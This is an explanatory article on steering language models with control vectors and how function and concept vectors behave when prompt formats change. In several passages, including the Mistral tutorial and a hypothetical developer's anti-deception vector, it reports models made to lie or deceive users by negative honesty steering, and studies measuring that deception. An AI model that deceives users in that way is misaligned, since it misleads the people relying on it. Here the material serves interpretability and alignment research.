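# Specific and abstract control vectors: steering language models when the inputs change

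## What a control vector is and how a change of inputs can break it

A control vector, also called a steering vector, is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a language model's internal state while the model is running, to change how it behaves. For instance, adding a vector for honesty should make the model's answers more honest, and subtracting it should make them less so. The developer does not change the prompt or retrain the model. However, someone must first compute the vector from example prompts, and the prompts the model receives in use are often unlike those examples. A vector that works well on the examples can then weaken, fail, or have unwanted effects.

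### Activations and the steering step

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. These numbers are the model's activations, and the running list is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. At any point, it is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers have written so far, and it does no processing itself. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. One can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

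Each layer writes to the stream in two ways. Its attention heads, which work in parallel, read information at some positions in the text and write it at another, and this is how anything gets from one token to the next. A small network called the MLP processes each position on its own. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, write the update as a sum:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + MLPₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

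Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and aₗⱼ is the output of attention head j in that layer. Everything arrives by addition, which is probably a good part of the reason why something as crude as steering works at all. The steering step just adds one more term:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the control vector and α is the steering strength, the number the developer multiplies v by before adding it. The later layers then use h′ instead of h.

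The sign of α sets the direction of the push, and its size sets the strength. In the vgel.me blog tutorial *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a small open model answers a question about what to tell your boss when you're late for work because of a late-night party. With an honesty vector at strength 2, the model recommends admitting what happened. At −2, it suggests telling the boss that the sky was green. At −1.5, it suggests a lie that might work, that the party was a work event.

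Papers differ in where they add the vector and how they scale it. Opiełka and colleagues add it only at the last token, while *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds it at every token after the user's prompt. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scales v by a further factor that evens out the size of the push between layers. A strength of 2 in one paper may therefore not be equivalent to a strength of 2 in another.

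### Computing the vector from pairs of prompts

The standard recipe is the mean difference. Panickssery and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with two options and made two copies of each. One copy ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. (One of their questions asks whether the model consents to a change that would have it speak in more slang.) They ran both copies through the model, recorded the activations at the answer letter, subtracted one from the other, and averaged over all N questions:

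v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

The two copies share every word except the last letter, so whatever they have in common should cancel.

A toy example shows what cancels and what may not. Suppose a model has only three dimensions. The first rises with honesty, the second marks the multiple-choice format, and the third marks the letter B. The dimensions of a real model seldom have such clear meanings. A developer has two questions, and the honest answer to both happens to be B.

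| Question | Honest answer (B) | Deceptive answer (A) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5, 2) | (1, 5, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 5, 2) | (0, 5, 0) | (4, 0, 2) |
| Mean | (3.5, 5, 2) | (0.5, 5, 0) | (3, 0, 2) |

The format is 5 in every prompt, so it cancels out of the vector, but the letter remains. In an open conversation with activations (1, 0, 0), steering with α = 0.5 gives (2.5, 0, 1). Honesty rises by 1.5, but the model is also pushed towards the letter B, even though the conversation offers no options to choose from. If the developer swaps the two letters in question 2, its difference becomes (4, 0, −2), the mean becomes (3, 0, 0), and the push towards B disappears.

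In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised the letters for this reason, but on some of their datasets, steering still worked much better when the desired answer had one letter than when it had the other.

Even with the letters balanced, an average over multiple-choice questions finds the direction that separates honest from deceptive *multiple-choice answers*. In conversation, the model may separate honest from deceptive replies along a different direction, in which case steering with even the clean vector (3, 0, 0) would be of little use.

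### History

The method in its present form dates from 2023. In August, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from its activations on "Love" and added the difference while the model was completing other text. This technique, called activation addition, needed only one pair of prompts, whereas earlier work had mostly searched for such vectors by optimisation. In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave a single name to reading a concept off the activations and controlling it by changing them. Its main worked example was honesty. It mostly used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of differences varies most, whereas others take the mean. In December, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition,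 which used hundreds of pairs instead of one, and tested it on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 papers and listed robustness to unfamiliar inputs among the improvements the method still needed before practical use.

### When the inputs change

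A control vector's extraction distribution is the kind of prompts it was computed from, and its application distribution is the kind of prompts it is used on. The vector is working in distribution when the two match and out of distribution when they differ. The difference is called a distribution shift.

Almost anything about a prompt can change. Tan and colleagues inserted instructions to show more or less of the behaviour, either before the user's question or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chat model). In some tests, the system prompt and the user's message contained opposite instructions. Opiełka and colleagues changed the language and switched the answer format from multiple-choice to open-ended. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, moved from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. *On the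 Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) covers changes of topic and genre.

A change of task can also weaken a vector's effect or strengthen it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports tests of writing-style vectors on summarising and email writing, which differed from the setting the vectors were extracted in. The vectors for second-person narration and for text with headers transferred poorly, while the vector for a tweet-like style had a stronger effect than before. Part of the problem may be the strength α, since a value tuned on one task can be too weak or too strong for another, even when the direction is right.

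All of these cases arise because the formula uses the same v for every prompt. Zou and colleagues identified this as a drawback in 2023. To avoid it, they ran each new input through the model twice, under two contrasting instructions, and steered with the difference. This produces a new vector for every input. They found it considerably stronger, but it requires extra computation each time the model runs. A developer who wants one fixed vector has to account for the shift in inputs when choosing it.

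### Specific and abstract vectors

A developer who expects no shift can take the vector with the largest effect on the extraction prompts. A vector built or chosen for that effect is a *specific* vector. It may contain surface features of those prompts, such as the letter B in the toy example, along with the concept. In distribution, these features may do no harm or even help. An *abstract* vector is chosen because it represents the concept in the same way across contexts.

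The distinction between specific and abstract vectors follows Opiełka and colleagues, who define abstraction as encoding a relation while discarding surface details. One of their relations is "antonym". Their open-ended prompts list pairs such as *goofy* and *serious* and leave the last answer blank. Their multiple-choice prompts offer four words labeled with letters and stop at an open bracket, where the next token should be a letter. A specific vector from the multiple-choice prompts represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", while an abstract one represents "antonym". Their function vectors are the clearest example of specific vectors, and each sums the outputs of the attention heads with the largest causal effect on a task. The clearest example of abstract vectors is their concept vectors, which sum the outputs of heads whose activity groups prompts by concept, whatever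 the format.

"Specific" and "abstract" describe how someone selected a vector, not how well it performs. A specific vector may transfer well to other inputs, and an abstract one may hardly change the output even if it represents its concept faithfully. An ordinary mean-difference vector from a single prompt format counts as specific until someone shows that it also works on other inputs.

### Many contexts or many behaviours

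People in this field use "general" to mean either that a vector works in many contexts or that it changes many behaviours. Most developers would like a vector that is broad in contexts and narrow in behaviours, such as one that makes a model more honest in French, in emails and in quizzes, and alters nothing else. Another vector might work only on English quizzes and also make the model terse and quick to refuse. The terseness and the refusals are spillover, meaning changes in behaviour outside the intended domain.

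Spillover is common. Ong and colleagues steered around fifty behaviours in each of three open models and had a separate model score every output on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour typically changed roughly 22 to 33 others, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the changes. The number of behaviours affected varied widely. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 others, while steering towards the detection of harmful intent affected 9. The scores pool six sets of prompts, so these counts show how many behaviours changed but not how widely each change held across contexts.

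Yang and colleagues measured the intended effect and the side effects separately for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. When the prompts changed from English to another language, the intended effect often persisted, but the side effects tended to grow, and answers became less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. If they had measured only the intended effect, these methods would have seemed robust.

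### A vector against deception

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to deceive its users less. She computes the vector from multiple-choice questions with one honest and one deceptive option, because they are quick to write and easy to score. She then uses the vector in open conversation, where the model has no options to choose from and may deceive by leaving something out.

Some control vectors keep working when the inputs change. Panickssery and colleagues extracted their vectors from multiple-choice questions and could also use them to steer free-form answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests honesty vectors on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Llama-3.3-70B was honest in 53.6% of cases without steering and in 75.5% to 81.2% with steering, depending on which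 of three methods was used. The gains were smaller on less familiar scenarios, such as those about statistics.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tested subtracting deception vectors on prompts where the model deceived without being instructed to. For deception by omission, the average deception score without steering was 49.7. A vector from prompts that told the model to deceive lowered the score to 14.2 at a strength of −1.5. A vector from the model's own responses during spontaneous deception, which one would expect to match better, raised it to 75.4 at the same strength. Much of the text it produced at that strength was incoherent, and at −0.5 the same vector lowered the score to 37.4. Still, a developer who chose a vector only by matching the kind of deception would have picked the wrong one. The result also depended on the strength and on where in the text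 the activations came from.

The developer in the example can keep the vector that most reduces deceptive answers to her multiple-choice questions, though some of its effect may depend on letters and brackets. Or she can look for a vector that represents deception the same way in a quiz and in a conversation, but that vector may be weaker in the quiz, perhaps in both. Whether she has to give up strength to get generality is an empirical question.

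## Vectors chosen for their effect on the answer

Function vectors apply selection by effect most strictly, since they are built from only the attention heads that contribute most to the right answer. Researchers developed them for small word tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, rather than for traits like honesty. Each prompt in these tasks has one correct next word, so a head's effect is easy to measure as the change in that word's probability.

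### From a hot/cold prompt to a vector

A few-shot prompt gives a model several worked examples and then a query. Given the examples *hot → cold* and *big → small* and the query *clean →*, a good model answers *dirty* without being told that the task is to find opposites. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. To answer, the model has to move information about the task from the examples to the last token.

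In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for that information. They first tried a crude method, averaging the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts. They then gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a word with no examples and added the average while it processed the word. The model produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a more effective vector, they turned to the attention heads, which must carry the information to the last token.

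Their tool was activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another and seeing what changes. Opiełka and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts:

- Clean: *hot → cold*, *big → small*, *clean → ?*
- Corrupted: *house → cold*, *eagle → small*, *clean → ?*

The corrupted prompt has the same layout, the same example answers and the same query. But no relation connects its pairs, so the model has little reason to answer *dirty*. The procedure is then:

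1. Run the model on many clean prompts, record what each head outputs at the last token, and average. Call the average for head *a* its clean mean, ā.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and note the probability of the correct answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the output of one head replaced by its clean mean, and note the probability again.
4. Repeat for every head and for many corrupted prompts.

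The rise in probability between steps 2 and 3 is the head's *causal indirect effect* on that prompt:

CIE(a, p̃) = P(correct | p̃, with a := ā) − P(correct | p̃)

Here p̃ is the corrupted prompt. A head with a large effect can restore the right answer on its own, even though the examples in front of the model are nonsense. Its *average indirect effect* (AIE) is the mean over prompts and datasets, where a dataset for Opiełka and colleagues is one concept in one format:

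AIE(a) = (1/|D|) Σ_d [ (1/|P̃_d|) Σ_p̃ CIE(a, p̃) ]

D is the collection of datasets, and P̃_d is the set of corrupted prompts in dataset d. To illustrate the ranking, suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 on a corrupted antonym prompt and 0.10 on a corrupted plural prompt.

| Head | Antonym, after patching | Effect | Plural, after patching | Effect | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
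| A | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.005 |

A researcher who keeps the top K = 2 heads keeps A and B. The function vector for a task t is the sum of their clean means on that task:

v_t = Σ ā_t, over the top K heads

The antonym vector and the plural vector therefore come from the same two heads and differ only in what those heads output on antonym and plural prompts.

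Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 in the largest Llama 2 model. Opiełka and colleagues found that most heads have an average effect of about zero, while a few have large effects. Their best-performing settings used between 1 and 5 heads. In the smallest Llama model they tested, the vector is the output of a single head rather than a sum.

This selection improved accuracy. Over six tasks, GPT-J answered 5.5% of bare queries correctly with no vector added, 9.5% with the averaged residual stream and 57.5% with the function vector. These figures exclude queries that the model gets wrong even with ten proper examples. The vectors also worked when the prompt format changed. With 20 other templates, which varied the prefixes and the separators between words, average accuracy on bare queries was 40.0%, compared with 6.2% without the vector. In the sentence *When I think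 of the word "x", it usually means*, the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%. Todd and colleagues concluded that function vectors are robust to changes in context.

### What a short list of heads can miss

Patching one head at a time finds heads that have a large effect individually, but it is less suited to finding work that many heads share. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how models of 3 to 4 billion parameters learn made-up labels for sentences, such as *foo* for pleasant ones and *bar* for complaints. About ninety heads helped read off the right label. None directly added more than 0.2 nats (a unit of log-probability), and amplifying a few could not replace the rest. Arbitrary labels are probably a harder case than antonyms, which the model already knows, so this result does not contradict the success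 of GPT-J's ten heads. It is still a reason not to treat the top K heads as the whole mechanism.

Another restriction is to patch only the last token. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), replacing activations at one position never transferred a task to a new prompt, but replacing them at several positions did 96% of the time. The paper attributes the success of function vectors to averaging over many prompts, which would capture information that a single prompt spreads over several tokens.

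Useful heads can also be found without measuring their indirect effect. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) ranks heads by how far their outputs depart from what their average attention patterns predict. The resulting vectors transferred about as well as those from causal selection and took a fraction of the computation.

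### One concept in two formats

The templates that Todd and colleagues varied still presented plain word pairs or sentences to complete. A multiple-choice question is a bigger change, because the model has to compare options and pick a label. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson reported in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) that function vectors are not invariant to this change. Opiełka and colleagues presented a fuller test at ICLR in 2026.

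They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. They ran 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations, 1,050 in total, through two Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7B and 72B). For every prompt they summed the outputs of the top heads, then compared the sums by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

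In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors for antonyms grouped by prompt format, with a mean cosine of 0.90 within a format. Vectors for a single concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so the function vectors did not represent concepts alone. Across all four models, function vectors reflected the question type more strongly than concept vectors did.

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether the vectors differ because one format calls for a word and the other for a letter. They removed the letters from the options and had the model answer with the word itself, and the multiple-choice vectors still clustered together.

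The recipe suggests a better explanation. Unlike a mean-difference vector, a function vector is computed without any subtraction that could cancel the format. The corrupted prompts are used only to rank the heads, and the vector is the sum of the chosen heads' average outputs over clean prompts. If those outputs contain anything that reflects the format, it stays in the vector.

Adding more examples in the same format would not remove that format from the vector either. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the function vector of a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors from its individual examples, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 between the two. If every example has the same format, every term in the sum can carry that format.

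How much does near-orthogonality rule out? Less than it may seem. Suppose that each vector has a concept part of size 1 and a format part of size 3, along separate dimensions:

| Vector | Antonym | Translation | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Translation, open-ended | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Antonym, multiple choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Translation, multiple choice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

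The two open-ended vectors represent different concepts but have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.90, while the two antonym vectors have a cosine of only 1/10 = 0.10 even though their antonym parts are identical. Subtracting the average of each format from its vectors would leave the two antonym vectors pointing in the same direction. Real vectors may not be built this way, but the reported similarities are compatible with a shared concept part hidden by a much larger format part. A low cosine also does not mean that a vector will fail on other prompt templates. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that the cosine between two vectors hardly predicts whether one works on the other's template.

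A change of language can matter much less than a change of question type. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted translation vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, then tested them on 120 English words with translations in ten languages. A vector from one language pair moved the correct translations in the other languages up the model's ranking of next tokens. This does not necessarily mean the model translated correctly, because a token can climb thousands of places and still be far from the top. Depending on the model, 6 to 8 of the top 10 heads were the same for all the translation directions compared. The prompts were always word pairs, and only the target language changed. A function vector can apparently work across target languages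 and still be specific to one type of question.

### Different heads or different outputs

A function vector can depend on format in two ways. Different heads may matter in different formats, or the same heads may output different things in each.

Todd and colleagues had ranked heads on open-ended English prompts, but Opiełka and colleagues averaged each head's effect over all the formats and used one list of heads for every prompt. (For Qwen 2.5 72B, they left out two datasets with anomalous scores, which did not change the top five heads.) The same heads therefore produced both the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for "antonym". Since these vectors point in different directions, the similarity results suggest that the heads' outputs change with the format.

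The list may lean towards open-ended prompts, because they make up two thirds of the datasets and because averaging probability changes gives the most weight to formats in which patching has large effects. Opiełka and colleagues largely addressed this concern with a further test in Llama 3.1 70B, in which they ranked the heads for each format separately and compared the top tens. Three heads appeared in all three lists, and six appeared only in the multiple-choice list. If function vectors contain an abstract representation of "antonym", the three shared heads are the natural place to look for it.

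On multiple-choice prompts alone, the outputs of these three heads grouped by concept, and did so more clearly than the outputs of the six heads unique to multiple choice. But for the same concept, their outputs on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were again nearly orthogonal. Opiełka and colleagues infer that even these heads are specific to a format, though they allow that an abstract signal might be present in a form that cosine similarity does not detect. As the numbers above show, that signal could even be an ordinary direction in the activations, if the part that encodes format is large enough. The test does establish that choosing heads that matter in every format is not enough to get a vector that looks the same in every format.

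### Patching from one format into another

So far, the clean and corrupted prompts have shared a format, which might favour format-specific heads. Opiełka and colleagues therefore patched clean means from one format into corrupted prompts of another. The table gives the largest average indirect effect of any head in Llama 3.1 70B, and how many of the five strongest heads were also among the usual top five for function vectors.

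| Clean means from | Corrupted prompts in | Largest effect | Usual heads among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

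Some of the usual function-vector heads appeared in every combination, but the top concept-vector heads did not appear in any. So the heads behind function vectors matter across formats, even though their outputs depend on the format.

A head's output on multiple-choice prompts can raise the probability of the right answer on an open-ended English prompt by 0.23, whereas the reverse transfer raises it by at most 0.02. The 0.23 increase is hard to explain unless the two formats share something. It is consistent with the head's output having a modest part that both formats share and a large part specific to each format.

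The reason the reverse direction fails is less clear. Information that the task is "antonym" may not be enough when the model must also compare four options and find the right letter. Or perhaps no single head can do much for a corrupted multiple-choice prompt, wherever its output comes from. The six combinations include no transfer from multiple choice to multiple choice, so they cannot separate these explanations.

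The asymmetry is mildly encouraging for the developer who computes a deception vector from quiz questions and uses it in conversation, since she is transferring it in the direction that works better. But it is only a hint, because word tasks with one correct answer are very different from deception, and patching replaces the output of one attention head, while steering adds a vector to the whole residual stream.

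### Instructions and demonstrations

A user can set a task with worked examples or with an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model forms the same internal representation in both cases.

They had to adapt the procedure because an instruction has no example pairs to shuffle. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the instruction with text of similar length and probability that gave no information about the task. They used sequences of unrelated tokens, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks, and averaged over the three. Using about fifty tasks, they picked the top 20 heads for instructions and, separately, the top 20 for demonstrations. The instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below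 20% to above 50% in the best models.

The two lists of 20 heads were mostly different. They shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. This overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads from models of this size would share less than one head on average. Even in the shared heads, instructions and demonstrations produced less similar outputs than short and long instructions did.

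If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should work better than adding either one. It did in three of the four main models. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the fixed layer at which Davidson and colleagues added the vectors seems to have been a poor choice. But adding two vectors is also a stronger intervention than adding one, so as a control they added the same vector twice. For some models and tests, this did about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit is just amplification. The doubled vector matched the pair less often when they chose the best layer for each model, or when they tested the vectors in a setting unlike the one the vectors came from. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from complementary information, but they leave open how much.

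They also built hybrid vectors, taking the heads from one method and the recorded outputs from the other. All of these did worse than the vector whose heads and outputs both matched the test. Hybrids that combined heads chosen with instructions and outputs from demonstrations usually lost less accuracy than the opposite pairing. The choice of heads clearly matters here, as well as their outputs.

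Models that process both images and text provide contrary evidence. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) found that text examples, image examples and written instructions for the same task lead to similar internal states near the end of the prompt. Averaged over six tasks, Idefics2 answered 51% of image queries correctly when the state from text examples was patched in, compared with 43% when it was prompted with image examples.

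Luo and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at one layer, though, while Davidson and colleagues summed the outputs of 20 heads. The stream contains everything the layers have added so far, including the output of heads that have little causal effect on their own. Both findings can be true if a model forms a common representation of the task that the top-ranked heads do not isolate. Davidson and colleagues say they can show only that their method did not find a common representation, not that none exists. Ranking heads by their effect on the answer was not designed to find one, since it ignores whether a head's output stays the same when the format changes.

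## Vectors chosen for sameness across formats

To find heads whose output does stay the same, one can rank heads by sameness instead of effect. In their 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues write the ideal as

f(t(x)) = f(x)

Here x is a prompt, f(x) is the model's internal representation of it, and t is any change that keeps the concept, such as translating the prompt or turning it into a multiple-choice question. Real heads at best come close to meeting this condition, so each one is scored by how close it comes, using representational similarity analysis, a method from cognitive neuroscience.

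### The concept score

The procedure for one attention head is:

1. Run the model on prompts that cover several concepts in several formats, and record the head's output at the last token of each.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every two outputs. This gives a matrix with one row and one column per prompt.
3. Make a second matrix of the same size, with a 1 wherever two prompts share a concept and a 0 everywhere else, whatever their formats.
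4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two matrices, counting each pair of prompts once.

Spearman's correlation replaces the values with their ranks before correlating them, so only the order of the cosines matters. The result is the head's concept score, which is high when the pairs that share a concept have the highest cosines.

This example uses two concepts, antonym and translation, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice (MC) prompt, which gives four prompts and six pairs. The table shows each pair's cosine for two invented heads, with its rank in brackets (6 is the highest).

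| Pair | In common | Concept matrix | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym MC | Concept | 1 | 0.80 (6) | 0.30 (4) |
| Translation open, translation MC | Concept | 1 | 0.70 (5) | 0.25 (3) |
| Antonym open, translation open | Format | 0 | 0.30 (4) | 0.90 (6) |
| Antonym MC, translation MC | Format | 0 | 0.25 (3) | 0.85 (5) |
| Antonym open, translation MC | Neither | 0 | 0.10 (1) | 0.10 (1) |
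| Antonym MC, translation open | Neither | 0 | 0.15 (2) | 0.15 (2) |

The two 1s in the concept matrix tie for the top ranks and get 5.5 each, and the four 0s get 2.5 each. The mean rank is 3.5, so the 1s lie 2 above it and the 0s lie 1 below it. For head X, the products of the deviations add up to 12, and the score is 12/√(17.5 × 12) ≈ 0.83. For head Y, the two pairs that share a concept have ranks 4 and 3, which average to the mean rank, so the score is 0. If the second matrix marked shared formats instead of shared concepts, head Y would score 0.83 and head X would score 0.

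The highest possible score in this small example is 0.83, because a matrix of 0s and 1s has many ties. With seven concepts and 1,050 prompts, as in the 2026 study, the maximum is about 0.60. Scores from different sets of prompts are therefore not directly comparable.

A head can also score high even if its output depends on format. Head X would still get 0.83 if its same-format cosines were 0.65 and 0.60, because both are still below 0.70. In the real data, about a third of the pairs that share a concept also share a format, so part of a head's score can come from matches within a single format.

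The procedure only needs prompts whose concept and format are known, so it doesn't require a correct next word. In principle, the developer with the deception vector could score heads on honest and deceptive answers in quizzes and in conversations, even though a conversation may have no single word whose probability activation patching could track.

### From heads to concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues build concept vectors the same way as function vectors, but from the K heads with the highest concept scores. Each format still has its own antonym vector, and the method still doesn't subtract the format. If the heads are well chosen, the vectors should still be similar across formats.

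In all four models, concept vectors reflected the concept more strongly than function vectors did. In Llama 3.1 70B, they grouped by concept across formats, but some grouping by format remained, as one would expect from a score that depends only on order. The mean cosine within a format type was 0.55 for concept vectors, compared with 0.90 for function vectors.

The 2025 study was a smaller version of this one, with two Llama models and the top three heads. Its vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In the 70B model, prompts with one worked example still grouped by surface form, while prompts with two began to group by concept. The vectors could represent the right concept even when the model then answered incorrectly, so Opiełka and colleagues described them as feature detectors.

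The method failed for "previous" and "next", for which no head scored above 0.16, whereas the best head for verbal concepts such as "antonym" reached 0.75. The 70B model still correctly answered 98% of items from familiar lists, such as weekdays, and 62% of items in which it had to pick the symbol before or after a marker. So a model can do a task fairly well without an abstract vector for it, or at least without one that cosine similarity can detect, and such a vector may not exist for every concept a developer cares about.

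### Overlap with the function-vector heads

The two rankings pick different heads. The table, from Opiełka and colleagues, shows how many heads appear in the top K of both. The last column shows the number that two random lists of 100 would share on average.

| Model | K = 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Chance at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
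| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The vectors used in practice sum only a few heads, and at that size the two kinds of vector have no heads in common. Two unrelated rankings would probably share none either, since the models have between 784 and 5,120 heads, so the lack of overlap does not show that a head can't both represent a concept and affect the answer. At K = 100, the lists share roughly three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance. Part of the excess may arise because both kinds of head sit in similar layers, and most heads that far down the list have only a small effect on the answer. "Largely distinct" fits the top heads well but the longer lists less well, especially in the smaller models.

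### Why patching can miss a head that matters

On their conference poster, Opiełka and colleagues draw from this the strong conclusion that the abstract representations exist but are not the ones that drive in-context learning. Their main evidence is that activation patching did not pick out the concept heads, even when the clean and corrupted prompts had different formats. Concept vectors also do little when added to a query with no examples.

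But this kind of patching can miss a head that the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with two small circuits in which a component C depends on A and B.

| Circuit | Restore A alone in a failing run | Disrupt A alone in a working run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still wrong | The answer is lost |
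| C needs either A or B | The answer returns | No effect, because B is still right |

If concept heads are like A in the top row, patching them one at a time into corrupted prompts won't identify them, even though the model depends on them. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for a simplified one-block model, the two tests measure generally unrelated quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

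Averaging can also hide a head's contribution. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates heads that support the right answer from heads that oppose it in three small Pythia models. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy in all six settings, and the same head could oppose the answer on one task and support it on another. Such a head might have an average effect near zero over seven concepts even though it affects each one.

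Conversely, a concept may be readable from a head that does nothing with it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports that classifiers could identify the kind of task from the top five heads with 76% to 93% accuracy in three models, but notes that this does not show that the model uses the information. A high concept score does not show this either, so testing whether a model needs its concept heads requires removing them.

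### Removing the heads in 17 models

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, did this in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns. Each prompt began with three solved examples, followed by seven new words in the same pattern, such as AAABAAA. The model then had to give the eighth word, which in this case is B.

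The researchers gave every head a concept score from 1,200 prompts. The prompts covered eight patterns in English words, German words and symbols, each as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They ranked the function-vector heads with a faster approximation of patching. In Llama 3.1 70B, 95% of the top 20 heads it picked were the same as with full patching. They then removed heads from each list, starting at the top, by setting their outputs to zero at every token, and measured accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random, five times.

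They were mainly interested in heads whose outputs resemble human brain activity on the same task, but they also ranked heads by what they attend to. These other rankings are useful for comparison. The figures are the largest loss of accuracy beyond that from removing random heads, averaged over the models.

| Heads removed in order of | Largest extra loss (points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
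|---|---|---|
| Effect on the answer (function vectors) | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept score (concept vectors) | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |

In all 17 models, removing concept heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that concept heads play no part in performance. Removing function-vector heads did about twice the damage with fewer heads removed, which supports ranking heads by their effect.

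The concept heads themselves may account for only part of the 20.7-point drop. In a model with 5,120 heads, 19.5% is about a thousand heads, while a concept vector sums the outputs of about five. Lists that long probably share many heads with the function-vector ranking, so some of the drop may come from those shared heads. Removing only the concept heads that are absent from the function-vector list would show how much.

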